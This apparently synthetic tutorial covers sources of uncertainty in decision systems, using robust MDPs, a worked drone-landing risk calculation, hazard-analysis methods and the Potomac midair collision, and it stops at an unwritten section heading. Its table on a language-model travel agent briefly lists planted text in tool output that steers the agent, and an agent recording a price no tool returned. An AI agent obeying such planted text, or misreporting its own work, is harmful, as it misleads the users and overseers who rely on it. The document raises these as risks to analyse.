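# Sources of uncertainty in decision systems: imprecise models, noisy sensors, lossy channels and human operators

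## The decision loop and what a guarantee of robustness says

A decision system is a machine, or a machine together with people, that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses actions. Examples include a delivery drone and a program that advises the controllers of a spacecraft when to change orbit. Such a system works only from sensor readings, messages and a model of how the world behaves, and each of these can be wrong. Research on decision-making under uncertainty studies how to choose well when they may be wrong, and what anyone can guarantee beforehand about the result. It draws on artificial intelligence, control theory and formal verification (the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically).

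### Once round the loop

In one example, a drone has to land on a pad, and a remote operator (the person who supervises, advises or approves the system's decisions) can approve or refuse the landing. The loop starts in the world, where something may be lying on the pad and the wind may gust. A camera reports the pad as "obstructed" or "clear", and the report can be false. If the report is "obstructed", the drone asks the operator over a radio link, which can drop the question or the answer. The operator looks at the picture and replies, sometimes wrongly. The drone then lands or flies to another site, which changes what its camera sees next and closes the loop.

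Each of these is a source of uncertainty, a place in the decision loop where events can differ from the system's assumptions. The decision step is also a source, though it is easier to overlook. Engineers derive the drone's decision rule from a model of the rest of the loop, which includes an error rate for each part. If one of these rates is wrong, the rule may be bad even when the software runs perfectly.

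The drone also needs a fallback for when an expected message or answer does not come, and here it diverts to the other site. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, counts both asking and diverting among the actions open to a system. Asking is a form of abstention, which can pass the decision to a human. Diverting is a "safe" action, which gives up peak performance for an outcome that stays predictable in every state compatible with the observation.

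Real machines are more complicated than a single loop. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) describe a quadrotor whose object detector runs about 30 times a second, its map about twice, its trajectory planner about 10 times and its flight controller about 200 times. They recommend thinking of such a system as a graph of components that pass information to one another. The quadrotor's planner may plan five times on the same map, so it can act on outdated information even when every component works as designed.

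### States, actions and policies

To reason about the loop mathematically, one first needs the state, a description of everything in the situation that matters for what happens next (for the drone: pad blocked or clear, and whether it is approaching, landed, diverted or crashed). The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which consists of states, actions and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next:

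A Markov decision process (MDP) is a tuple (S, s₀, A, P), where S is the set of states, s₀ is the starting state, A is the set of actions, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

Many versions add a reward for each state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action given what the system has observed. In an MDP the system observes the state, so the policy can be as simple as π : S → A.

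The drone does not see the state. It sees a camera report, and for that case there is the partially observable MDP, or POMDP, which adds a set Z of possible observations and their probabilities:

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a tuple (S, s₀, A, P, Z, O), where O(z | s, a) is the probability of observing z in state s after action a.

The policy now has to work from a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state: π : Distr(S) → A. Suppose one pad in fifty is obstructed, and the camera misses one obstruction in twenty but never raises a false alarm. The belief that the pad is obstructed is 2% before the camera reports and falls to about 0.1% after a report of "clear".

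Modelling the sensor as imperfect makes the best policy harder to compute. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) notes that a computer can find the best policy for common goals in an MDP in polynomial time, but that the general problem for POMDPs is undecidable, so no algorithm solves every case. The drone's problem is decidable only because its task ends after two or three steps.

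Decision systems face two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation that arises anew on each occasion, so more data will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of a fact or a rate, which more data can reduce.

Badings and colleagues illustrate both kinds of uncertainty with a car. The same push from the engine does not produce exactly the same speed each time, and no practical amount of measuring will change that. But if the owner knows only that the car weighs between 950 and 1050 kg, weighing it will reduce the uncertainty. Both kinds can also occur together. Whether the drone's camera misses the box on the pad this time is aleatoric, but somebody had to estimate how often it misses boxes, so there is also epistemic uncertainty about that rate.

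An ordinary MDP or POMDP handles the first kind well and the second badly, because it allows only one probability per transition. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, call the requirement to know these probabilities precisely "often prohibitive in practice". Engineers usually have a point estimate instead, a single number used for an unknown quantity, such as "5% of obstacles are missed". Badings and colleagues name lost messages and operators' responses as typical cases. They add that the best policy is usually very sensitive to small changes in the probabilities, so an error too small to notice in the data can still make the decision noticeably worse.

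### What "verifiably robust" means

In the same 2023 paper, Badings and colleagues list uncertainty about technological, social, environmental and financial factors in business, about greenhouse gas emissions and concentrations in climate modelling, about imprecise sensors and lossy channels in robotics, and about the expected responses of a human operator in decision support. They write that strict safety requirements call for decisions that are "verifiably robust against uncertainty", and that such robustness requires "precise knowledge about the nature of uncertainty". *Intelligent and Dependable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Jansen, 2023) contains nearly the same passage, without the climate example.

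Neither text argues for the claim where it appears. Badings and colleagues cite only a review of the international business literature for it, which is an unlikely source for a theorem about safety. The claim seems right on one reading, but readers have to reconstruct that reading from the mathematics in the rest of the paper.

That mathematics starts from an uncertainty set, the collection of values or probability distributions considered possible. The simplest is an interval, such as "between 3% and 8% of obstacles". (When to use a set and when a probability is a separate choice.) An MDP whose transition probabilities are known only to lie in such a set is a robust MDP, also called an uncertain MDP. One can picture it as a game. The system picks actions, and an opponent, which the literature calls nature, picks the least favourable probabilities that the set allows. A policy π then comes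 with a guarantee if somebody has proved that

P(failure under π in M) ≤ b for every model M in the set,

where b is the bound. "Verifiably robust" means that such a proof exists and that b is small enough for the purpose.

In an example from Badings and colleagues, an action leads to a first state with probability between 0.5 and 0.8 and to a second with probability between 0.2 and 0.4. If the first state is the desired one, its worst-case probability is 0.6 rather than 0.5, because the two probabilities must add up to one and the second can be at most 0.4.

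Software can do this on a larger scale. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) describes how PRISM, a widely used program for checking probabilistic models, accepts intervals in place of single probabilities and checks a property for every probability inside them. PRISM was the only tool entered in that category of the 2023 comparison the paper reports. The paper lists uncertain POMDPs, the class the drone belongs to, among future extensions.

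Good test results are a different kind of evidence from a guarantee. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes three tasks for testers: finding a disturbance that makes the system fail, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. The first two can show that a system is unsafe, but a search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists. The third gives an estimate, which can be too optimistic. For example, a drone that crashes on 1% of its landings has a 37% chance of completing 100 test landings without a crash. The textbook chapter *Sequential Decision Theory* makes a similar distinction in planning, between plans that work whatever nature does and plans with the best expected performance, whose merit shows only over many runs.

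A proof is not better than a test in every respect, because it guarantees only that failure is no more likely than b if the truth lies in the set. Simeone proves a version that makes this condition explicit. If a set of states contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α, and the system takes the action whose worst outcome within the set is best, then the system obtains at least that worst-case value with probability at least 1 − α. This follows because the action yields at least that value in every state in the set. The proof needs no other assumptions, but it offers no protection when the true state lies outside the set, which happens with probability at most α.

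*Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) reports a toy driving experiment in which a pretrained object detector judged from road images whether there was a hazard ahead, to the left or to the right. Losses under a rule that guarded only against the worst case inside the set began to climb once the permitted α passed about 3%, while the paper's proposed rule stayed stable. The experiment shows that a worst-case rule can become brittle when its set too often leaves out the truth, but it is a single simplified test, and the 3% figure should not be applied to other systems.

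A proof also covers only the part of the loop that its model includes. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) deals with verifying a system's discrete choices and deliberately leaves out the continuous control underneath. It notes, under future work, that probably nobody can guarantee correct sensor data, although a sensor may well come with a probabilistic guarantee of reliability. For the drone, a proof of this type might establish that it never lands on a pad it believes to be obstructed unless the operator has approved. That would be worth having, but it would not rule out landing on a box that the camera failed to see.

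A system that is robust against a set of models can also still have a bad outcome by chance, even when one of those models is correct. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) distinguishes risk-averse methods, which account for the worst tail of outcomes, from robust methods, which account for a set of plausible models, and concludes that safety under epistemic uncertainty requires both.

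The 2023 claim would be far too strong if it meant that one must know every probability exactly, since the point of an uncertainty set is to make that unnecessary. One can prove that a car's brakes suffice for any mass between 950 and 1050 kg without knowing its exact mass. But to choose which set the proof should cover, one needs a good reason to think that the mass lies in that range, and must know whether it stays fixed or changes with every passenger. Making the set enormous to be on the safe side also has a drawback. In Jansen's example of a spacecraft that must avoid other objects in orbit, greater uncertainty leads to more conservative policies and less informed decisions.

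### The drone in numbers

The landing drone is simple enough to work through by hand. Its designers have a point estimate for each thing that can go wrong.

| Symbol | Event | Place in the loop | Point estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | An obstruction lies on the pad | World | 0.02 |
| m | The camera misses an obstruction | Sensor | 0.05 |
| l | The exchange with the operator gets lost, and the drone diverts | Channel | 0.1 |
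| e | An operator who is reached wrongly approves the landing | Operator | 0.01 |
| g | A gust causes a crash, independently of the rest | World | 0.001 |

Landing on an obstructed pad counts as a crash. False alarms cost time and diversions but cause no crashes, so they drop out of the calculation. The drone lands on an obstruction in two ways. Either the camera misses it, with probability m, or the camera reports it, the exchange gets through and the operator wrongly says yes, with probability (1 − m)(1 − l)e. To survive, the drone must avoid both the gust and the obstruction, so

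P(crash) = 1 − (1 − g)(1 − q[m + (1 − m)(1 − l)e]).

With the estimates from the table, the square bracket comes to 0.05855 and the whole expression to 0.00217, or about 0.22%.

In a million approaches, about 20,000 meet an obstructed pad. The camera misses 1,000 of these obstructions and reports 19,000. Each report prompts a question to an operator, but 1,900 of the questions get lost and end in a diversion. Operators receive the other 17,100 and wrongly approve 171 landings. Gusts cause another 1,000 crashes. About one of these is also a landing on an obstructed pad, so the total is about 2,170 crashes.

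The crash probability must be at most 0.5% per landing, or 5,000 crashes per million landings. The point estimates are less than half this limit, but they may not be enough to show that the system meets the requirement.

The five numbers are estimates, so the calculation does not guarantee that the drone passes. An error in one of them can make it fail. If the miss rate is 20% instead of 5% and everything else is unchanged, the crash probability is 0.51%, which is too high. A guarantee would need a defensible range for each number and a bound on the crash probability that holds at the worst combination of values in those ranges.

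A more precise estimate of the 5% miss rate also would not show how the risk varies between landings. If the camera has the same 5% chance of missing an obstruction on every approach, every landing carries the same 0.22% risk of a crash. But suppose the camera never misses in daylight, when nine in ten landings take place, and misses half of all obstructions at dusk, when the rest take place. The average miss rate is still 5% and the average crash probability 0.22%, but a daylight landing now carries a risk of about 0.12% and a dusk landing about 1.1%, more than twice what the requirement allows. Testers who did not record the time of day would measure a 5% miss rate in both cases.

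## Listing the sources of uncertainty in a system

The landing drone's designers worked from a list of five error rates, and their calculation can be no better than that list. The list has no entry for the diversion site. About 18,800 approaches in a million end there, after a lost exchange or a refusal, and the calculation assumes that the site is always clear. If it were obstructed as often as the pad, and the drone landed there without looking, there would be about 377 more crashes per million approaches. The drone would still be within its 0.5% limit, but the designers would not have found the problem by collecting more data about the camera, because they would have measured only the errors on their list.

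### Following the signals

One way to make a fuller list is to follow each signal around the loop and ask what the designers assumed about it.

1. Draw the loop, with an arrow for everything that passes from one part to another. Include people, and also the things engineers tend to leave off the drawing, such as the clock, the stored map and the power supply.
2. Beside each arrow, write what the design assumes about the signal when it arrives, with a number and a unit if possible. "The height is right" is too vague to check, while "the height is within 2 metres" can turn out to be false.
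3. Ask how the assumption could be false. A signal can be wrong, missing, late, about something else, or correct but misunderstood.
4. For each answer, note what evidence exists about how often it happens, and whether any part of the system would notice.
5. Look for a single cause that would make several assumptions false at once.

For the arrow from the operator back to the drone, the design assumes that "yes" means the pad below this drone is clear now. The operator may be wrong, which is the rate e in the designers' list, or the answer may get lost, which is part of l. Asking the remaining questions reveals entries missing from the list. The operator may have approved a picture that is thirty seconds old, and somebody may have put a box on the pad since. An operator who supervises two drones may approve the wrong one. The operator may also think the question was whether the drone should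 keep trying.

In the fifth step, two of the original numbers turn out to be connected. The operator judges the pad from the drone's picture, so bad light affects both the camera's detector and the operator. Suppose that at dusk, when the detector misses half of all obstructions, operators also wrongly approve a fifth of the dark pictures they see. The crash probability of a dusk landing then rises from 1.1% to about 1.3%. The increase is small only because the drone never refers the obstructions its detector has missed to the operator. The connection would matter far more in a design that relied on the operator to catch those misses.

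A list of sources of uncertainty has no natural end, because one can always think of another, such as a bird sitting on a camera lens. It seems reasonable to drop an entry only if what the system does and what happens next would be the same whether the entry were true or false. Rarity alone is a poor reason to drop an entry at this stage, because nobody has yet measured how rare it is.

### What the established hazard methods find

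Safety engineers have traditionally done this kind of search by dividing a system into components, working out how each could fail, and combining the probabilities. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, object that many accidents happen although no component has failed. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs registered a landing. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded, as expected, but the software requirements did not mention this, and the software shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface.

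Their alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analysts decide which losses they want to prevent, draw the system as a structure of controllers and controlled processes, identify unsafe control actions, and then work out scenarios that could cause them. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* distinguishes four kinds of unsafe control action: a necessary command is not given, an unsafe command is given, a safe command comes too early or too late, or a command stops too soon or lasts too long. For the drone, an order to divert would be too late if it arrived when the battery could no longer get the drone to the other site.

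The search for scenarios resembles the signal-by-signal procedure. In STPA, each controller has a process model, which is the set of beliefs it forms from feedback about the thing it controls. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) traces a lander crash of this type to a process model in which the craft had already landed. The two procedures differ mainly in direction. STPA works backwards from losses, so analysts spend little time on harmless errors, and it is good at finding commands that are dangerous only at certain moments. The signal-by-signal procedure works forwards from the parts, which produces more trivial entries but can also reveal an error whose consequences nobody has considered.

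STPA produces scenarios but doesn't estimate how often they occur. Leveson and Thomas defend this for software and people because a failure probability assumes that failures are random, which they think software and human failures are not. But someone who needs a bound on the crash probability still needs a rate, or a range of rates, for each scenario.

They also report that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios the older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. This claim deserves some skepticism because it comes from the method's developers, who cite presentations at STPA workshops held at their own university for details of the comparisons. The results may also depend a good deal on the analyst. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal version of the last step, partly because new practitioners may get stuck and partly to help reviewers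 find gaps.

ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, puts more weight on the surroundings. It covers functions that work as specified but are not good enough for the situation, such as a camera system that cannot distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. Analysts look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that expose such a weakness, and for foreseeable misuse by drivers. They divide scenarios into known and unknown, and into hazardous and harmless, then try to shrink both hazardous groups.

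A team using this approach would probably find the drone's problem with dusk quickly, because low light is an obvious triggering condition for a camera. But the standard leaves broken hardware and deliberate attacks to other standards, so a team that used it alone might not list a cracked lens or a forged approval. STPA covers both in principle, but only if somebody thinks of them, and neither method can prove that a list is complete.

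### Comparing the list with other people's

A quick check is to compare the list with the sources other researchers have considered. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026) reviews 186 studies of cyber-physical systems, in which computers monitor and control physical processes, and sorts the causes of uncertainty into eight groups. The last column of the table compares these groups with the drone's five numbers.

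| Source group | Studies | Share of 186 | In the drone's original list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment and physical processes | 108 | 58% | Obstructions, gusts |
| Data, sensing and perception | 66 | 35% | Missed obstructions |
| Knowledge, models and decisions | 61 | 33% | Missing: the model assumes that the other site is clear |
| Communication and infrastructure | 61 | 33% | Lost exchanges |
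| Humans | 44 | 24% | Wrong approvals |
| Cybersecurity and adversaries | 42 | 23% | Missing: a forged approval |
| Requirements, specifications and testing | 30 | 16% | Missing: the crash limit ignores people standing near the pad |
| Runtime conditions and resources | 21 | 11% | Missing: too little battery left to divert |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a study can belong to several groups, and on average each belongs to 2.3.

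Khan and colleagues also sort the studies into 16 categories of uncertainty. Safety and specification is by far the largest, with 89 studies. The others are environment and models (53 each), randomness and the dynamics of the physical process (48 each), runtime context (45), faults (44), communication and timing (40), security (39), computing resources and data (24 each), observability (22), human interaction (21), decisions (17), deployment (16) and test scenarios (12).

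These categories are less useful as a checklist because they mix different sorts of things. Communication is a place in the loop, while randomness is a kind of uncertainty that can occur anywhere. Safety and specification uncertainty is mostly doubt about whether the system meets its requirements, which often results from uncertainty elsewhere. The mixture also explains why 53 studies fall under the environment as a category, but 108 fall under it as a source group. The source group includes weather, traffic, friction, changing loads and other disturbances in the physical process.

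The counts measure how many researchers wrote about each source of uncertainty, not how dangerous it is. A source may attract papers because it is easy to simulate or because a funder likes it. Ranking the sources by danger would require data on accidents or near misses, which the survey did not collect.

The figure of 44 also depends on how Khan and colleagues selected studies. Searches in three databases produced 2,960 records, and an automatic filter on venue and year removed 2,519 of them before anyone screened the titles. Khan and colleagues chose the venues deliberately, mainly from software engineering and neighbouring fields, and they acknowledge that this limits how far their findings generalise. Their list contains no human-factors journal and none of the main robotics conferences, and 72 of the final 186 studies come from a single journal, *IEEE Transactions on Industrial Informatics*.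 They describe human-related uncertainty as underrepresented compared with safety and reliability. With a different list of venues, the figure might have been much higher.

The counts are also slightly unreliable. A single author did the initial coding for each question, and the number of studies of environmental uncertainty appears as 53, 54 and 55 in different places. None of this matters much if one uses the groups only as prompts. The survey found 91 studies that locate uncertainty in operation, 35 in development or testing, and 59 in both, so it makes sense to revisit the list once a system is in service.

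### A test on the Washington collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River near Washington's Reagan airport, killing all 67 people on board. The system involved people and instruments, with no autonomous machine making the decisions. The collision is a useful example because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, measured or reconstructed the error in each signal. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, by the board's chair, Homendy, presents the full analysis. The collision is an easy test for listing sources of uncertainty, though, since everyone now knows where to look for them.

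The helicopter was flying south along the river on a published route with a ceiling of 200 feet. The airliner was circling to land on runway 33, and the approach to that runway crosses the route.

The first signal runs from the altimeter to the helicopter's pilots. They had to assume that the altimeter was accurate enough to keep them below 200 feet, but it probably read about 100 feet too low. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, so the altimeter may have shown about 178. Investigators found no abnormal wear that would have stopped it working normally. In an altimeter of this type, several small errors can add up even when each is within its permitted tolerance. Three other helicopters from the same battalion showed the same discrepancy. The pilots' check before take-off could not reveal the part of the error caused by airflow around the helicopter, because the rotor is not yet turning.

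A chart also belongs on the drawing, since it shows pilots where they may fly. At 200 feet over the eastern shore, a helicopter on this route would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on the correct approach to runway 33. The gap would shrink if the helicopter flew further west or the airliner came in low. Writing an error of 100 feet beside the 75-foot gap makes the problem obvious. Yet Homendy reports that neither the Army nor the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which published the route, had noticed that the low ceiling was incompatible with altimeter tolerances. Of 523 helicopter flights recorded on that stretch in about a year, 260 went above the ceiling at some point.

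Three pilots from the battalion told investigators they had assumed the route altitudes kept them clear of airliners, but the FAA said it had not designed the routes to do that. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes this kind of misreading to inconsistent and unclear guidance. Analysts should therefore carry out the second step of the procedure with both the users and the designers of a signal, who may be making different assumptions.

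The helicopter's radio lost words from two of the controller's messages. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew that a jet was circling to runway 33, but poor reception removed the word "circling". Seventeen seconds before the collision, he told them to pass behind the jet, but somebody in the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds and blocked the words "pass behind that". The crew answered that they had the aircraft in sight, which would have been a natural answer whether or not they had heard the instruction.

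The drone's designers planned only for an exchange that fails completely, in which case the drone diverts. Over the Potomac, part of a message was lost but the conversation continued, and no equipment could warn the controller that two transmissions had overlapped. A list that includes only "message lost" would omit undetected partial loss, which is more dangerous because it triggers no fallback.

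The controller also relied on the helicopter crew to see the airliner and stay away from it, a practice known as visual separation. When the controller first mentioned the jet, it was one of five airplanes approaching in the dark, each visible as a point of light. The helicopter's instructor pilot replied almost at once that he had it in sight. The NTSB concluded that he had not positively identified it and had probably picked out the wrong airplane. Only 5% to 7% of arrivals from the south used runway 33, so he had little reason to look for a jet coming from the left. Such replies were not reliable in general either, since another Army instructor admitted that he sometimes reported distant traffic in sight before he had seen it.

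The airline crew could not be expected to make up for this either. They apparently noticed the helicopter about one second before impact. Homendy cites a model in which the chance of spotting another aircraft reaches 85% only 12 seconds before a collision, even in daylight and at a closing speed of 120 knots.

The airliner had an automatic collision-avoidance system as a last defence. It can warn pilots of traffic and then, if the threat grows, instruct them to climb or descend. The crew received the warning about 20 seconds before the collision, but they were trained not to manoeuvre on a warning alone, and no instruction followed. Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, explains that the system gives no such instructions below 900 feet during a descent, a limit chosen to reduce nuisance alerts, and that it "worked as designed". In simulations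 of a newer system, lowering the limit to 300 feet cut the risk of a near collision by more than 90%.

Analysts following the procedure would have had a fair chance of finding each of these assumptions in advance. Altimeter tolerances, the geometry of the approach, the limits of human vision and the cut-off at 900 feet were all documented. Radar data also provided plenty of evidence that the margins were thin. Between January 2018 and February 2025, a helicopter on this route or a neighbouring one came within 500 feet of an airplane on 348 occasions.

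It is less clear that a team would have seen how the entries were related. Flying low near an airport made the vertical margin so small that an ordinary altimeter error could eliminate it. It also put both aircraft where city lights made them hard to see and the airliner's collision-avoidance system could give no instruction. Treating visual separation and that system as independent defences would have been far too optimistic, so the search for shared causes should be a separate step.

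Investigators found a faulty solder joint that made the helicopter's transponder send the wrong aircraft address, but it did not contribute to the accident. The route's design did contribute, and a search for broken parts alone would have missed it. It belongs under requirements and specifications, a group with only 30 of the 186 studies in the survey. One accident is not enough to rank the groups by danger, but it is a good reason not to judge their danger by the number of papers.

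### The same list for a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, often by calling other software. An agent that books travel, for example, might read prices through a search tool, reserve seats through an airline's remote service, and ask the user to approve each payment. The same questions apply to this agent, although its signals are mostly text.

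| Signal | What the design assumes | How that could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | It states everything that matters | The user thought it obvious that the flight must not leave at 5 a.m. |
| Output from a tool | It is true, current and complete | The page is old, the tool cut off the result, or an outsider planted text in it to steer the agent |
| Reply from a remote service | No reply means that nothing happened | The airline booked the seat and only the confirmation got lost, so a second attempt books another |
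| The user's approval | The user has understood the action | The user clicks "yes" out of habit, or the summary omits that the ticket is non-refundable |
| The agent's own notes | They record what happened in earlier steps | The model wrote down a price that no tool had returned |

If the agent receives no confirmation, it should first check whether the booking exists, unlike the drone, which can divert when it receives no signal. The approval has the same weakness as the "in sight" report over the Potomac, because the person gives the expected answer whether or not they have checked.

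Some entries are harder to quantify than anything in the cockpit. A web page, for example, has no written tolerance like an altimeter's. Planted text is even harder to quantify because whoever writes it can change it as soon as a defence works, so its frequency in last month's logs is a poor guide to next month's. Error rates measured on the underlying model may also no longer apply if the provider replaces it.

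The agent's errors and the user's can also share a cause, because the agent usually writes the summary on which the user bases the approval. If the agent has misread the price, the summary will contain the same mistake, and even a careful user will approve it. Showing the user the airline's own booking page would remove this shared cause, but it would not stop users from clicking "yes" out of habit.

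## Choosing a mathematical form for each source

Each entry on the list needs a mathematical form before anyone can calculate with it. The drone's designers used a single number for each of their five error rates, treating each as an exactly known probability. Nobody knows some of these probabilities that precisely. For other entries, such as a forged approval, a fixed probability may be the wrong kind of description.

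### A car of unknown mass

In Badings and colleagues' example, the owner of a car knows only that its mass m is between 950 and 1050 kg. Suppose the car is travelling at v = 20 metres per second and its brakes exert a force F of 5,000 newtons. Its stopping distance is mv²/(2F), which is 38 metres at the lowest mass and 42 metres at the highest. The owner can therefore guarantee a stop within 42 metres without knowing which masses are likely.

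The car has only one mass, even though we know only the range it lies in. It will stop before an obstacle 41 metres ahead every time if it weighs less than 1025 kg, and hit the obstacle every time if it weighs more. Treating every mass in the range as equally likely gives a 75% chance of stopping, which could be misread as one collision in every four emergency stops. Badings and colleagues argue that without information about how likely the different masses are, there is no logical justification for reasoning about the car with probabilities.

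The manufacturer's records could provide such information. If they showed that a quarter of all cars of this model weigh more than 1025 kg, the 75% would be justified for a car picked at random from the production line. It would still be a poor forecast of one particular car's stops over a year, because the car has the same mass at every stop.

### Six forms and what each asserts

The forms differ in how much they assert, and so in how much evidence they need.

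| Form | What it asserts | Evidence that would justify it | Guarantee it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known probability | The event happens at exactly this rate, afresh each time | A long record under unchanged conditions | An exact probability of failure |
| Prior over an unknown probability | The rate is unknown, but each possible value has a stated likelihood | Records of many comparable devices or days | An average probability of failure, or a bound that holds for, say, 99% of the prior |
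| Interval or other set of probabilities | The rate lies somewhere in the set | Counts with an error margin | A bound on failure for every rate in the set |
| Bounded disturbance | The disturbance never leaves its range | A physical limit | Success for every sequence of disturbances in the range |
| Finite list of environments | One of these complete models is true | A known set of alternatives, such as two types of camera | A bound on failure for every model on the list |
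| Adversary | Somebody chooses events in order to cause failure | A person with a motive and the means | A bound on failure against every strategy the model allows |

We could reasonably treat the probability of gusts at the drone's pad as known if a weather station had recorded them there for years. But if one gust makes another more likely, the MDP's state has to include whether it has just been gusty.

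A prior is natural when the designers have seen many examples of the thing whose rate is unknown. Suilen and colleagues describe a drone that flies in uncertain weather. Historical weather data give a distribution over days, and therefore over the drone's transition probabilities. The designers can then ask how likely the drone is to fly safely on a random day. The answer depends on whether the drone can observe the weather before choosing a policy or needs one policy for all weather. If the designers can't write the distribution down but have samples from it, such as demonstrations by several experts, some methods can still give a statistical guarantee for the next sample.

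An interval bounds a value without specifying which values inside it are likely. One can put a separate interval around each probability, or limit the total difference between the whole distribution and an estimate of it. Standard methods for both usually require the same events to be possible in every model in the set. They can represent uncertainty about how often the operator's answer gets through, but not about whether the drone's receiver works at all.

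A finite list of environments can express that doubt, because an event may be possible in one environment and impossible in another. The usual model is a multiple-environment MDP, a finite set of MDPs with the same states and actions but different transition probabilities. Which MDP the system is in is hidden from it, so its choices may need to depend on what has happened so far. One can also rewrite such a model as a POMDP in which the environment is a hidden part of the state.

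Badings and colleagues describe a drone by its position and velocity, which change at each step according to the motor force and a disturbance w, such as wind. If w follows a Gaussian distribution, one can calculate the probability that the drone stays inside a corridor, but no finite corridor is completely safe, because a Gaussian gives gusts of any strength some small probability. If w stays within a bounded range, it may be possible to prove that the drone never leaves the corridor. This is a stronger guarantee, but a single gust outside the range invalidates it. Assuming a bounded range also tends to make the drone more cautious than a probabilistic model would.

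Unlike nature in a robust MDP, an adversary who forges approvals is a real person who can respond to what the drone does, so designers have to decide what this person can do and see. Suilen and colleagues give an example in which nature picks a number between 0.1 and 0.9. A high number is bad for one of the system's two actions, and a low number is bad for the other. The system can guarantee an expected reward of only 55 if nature sees the action before picking, but 75 if it does not. A designer who wrongly assumes that an attacker cannot see the drone's actions would therefore overestimate the reward the drone can guarantee. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) covers games in which the transition probabilities are also uncertain. The drone would need such a model if it faced a forger and also had a camera of uncertain quality.

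Some doubts fit none of these forms well. Guo, Wan and colleagues (2022) review eight theories of belief in *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* and distinguish vagueness from lack of evidence. Better photographs will not settle whether a plastic bag on the pad counts as an obstruction, because the word "obstruction" is vague. The designers have to define it before they measure a miss rate.

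### Unknown once, or unknown every time

Two designers can agree that the drone's camera misses 5% of obstructions on average and still disagree about what will happen over 100 landings on obstructed pads. Suppose one of them believes that each miss is an independent 5% event. The chance of no miss in 100 is then

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

The other believes that the camera has a fixed miss rate, which is equally likely to be 2% or 8%. The average is again 5%, but the chance of no miss is

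½(0.98¹⁰⁰ + 0.92¹⁰⁰) ≈ 6.6%.

This is about eleven times as high. The fixed rate also raises the chance of ten or more misses from 2.8% to 13.9%, so an insurer who assumed independence would badly underestimate the risk of a very bad year. For a single landing, the two beliefs give the same prediction.

The two models also lead to different conclusions from the same data. If the camera completes all 100 landings without a miss, the designer who thought the rate was fixed at either 2% or 8%, with equal probability, should now be 99.8% sure that it is 2%. The designer who is certain of an independent 5% chance of a miss on each landing has learned nothing about the next one. Using a fresh coin toss to choose between 2% and 8% before each landing would not change this, because it is equivalent to an independent 5% chance.

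The same distinction applies to robust models, with a worst-case choice in place of the coin. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) defines uncertainty as static if nature chooses all the probabilities only once, and dynamic if nature chooses again each time the system visits a state.

Whether nature may change its choice often makes no difference to the guarantee. If the designers know only that the miss rate lies between 2% and 8%, the worst case for a crash is a miss rate of 8% on every landing. With the other four numbers at their point estimates, the bound on the crash probability is 0.28% whether or not nature may change its choice. Suilen and colleagues state as a general result that the bounds are equal for policies without memory, provided that the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that nature's choice in one situation does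 not restrict its choice in another.

The result can fail when the choices are linked. Suppose the drone serves two pads facing opposite ways, so a low sun dazzles the camera at one and helps it at the other. The miss rate is p at the first pad and 10% − p at the second, with p between 2% and 8%. If p is fixed, one obstructed landing at each pad produces 0.10 misses on average, whatever p is. If nature can choose p again before each landing, it can make the rate 8% both times, raising the average to 0.16 misses.

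*Robust Markov Decision Processes: An Introduction using Convex Optimization and Game Theory* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves more generally that if nature chooses again after seeing the current state, links between different states no longer restrict it.

Grand-Clément also shows what a system can gain by learning. In one example, a system repeatedly chooses between two actions without being told which leads to a good state and which to a bad one. If the answer is fixed, the system can try one action at random and then stick with whichever is good. Over ten rounds, ignoring the original example's discount on later rewards, it reaches the good state 9.5 times on average. The best policy that ignores the past can guarantee an average of only five. If nature can swap the actions before every round, past results don't help, and no policy can guarantee an average above five.

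The fixed version is more realistic for most estimation errors. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) quotes a 2005 paper by Iyengar, one of the founders of the field, who wrote that the true transition probabilities are fixed but the decision-maker does not know them exactly. He still used the version in which nature chooses again, because the fixed version is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. His choice errs on the safe side, since giving nature more freedom can never improve the worst case.

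The opposite mistake, treating a changing rate as fixed, is not safe. If a camera's lens slowly gets dirty, a proof that assumes a fixed miss rate may give too strong a guarantee, and a system that learned early that the camera was good may keep relying on it. Suilen and colleagues, citing Bovy and colleagues, report that the fixed and changing versions can also give different answers when the system cannot see the state, even if the set is rectangular. The landing drone receives only camera reports, so its designers should state which version they assume.

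### Whether the aleatoric-epistemic division holds up

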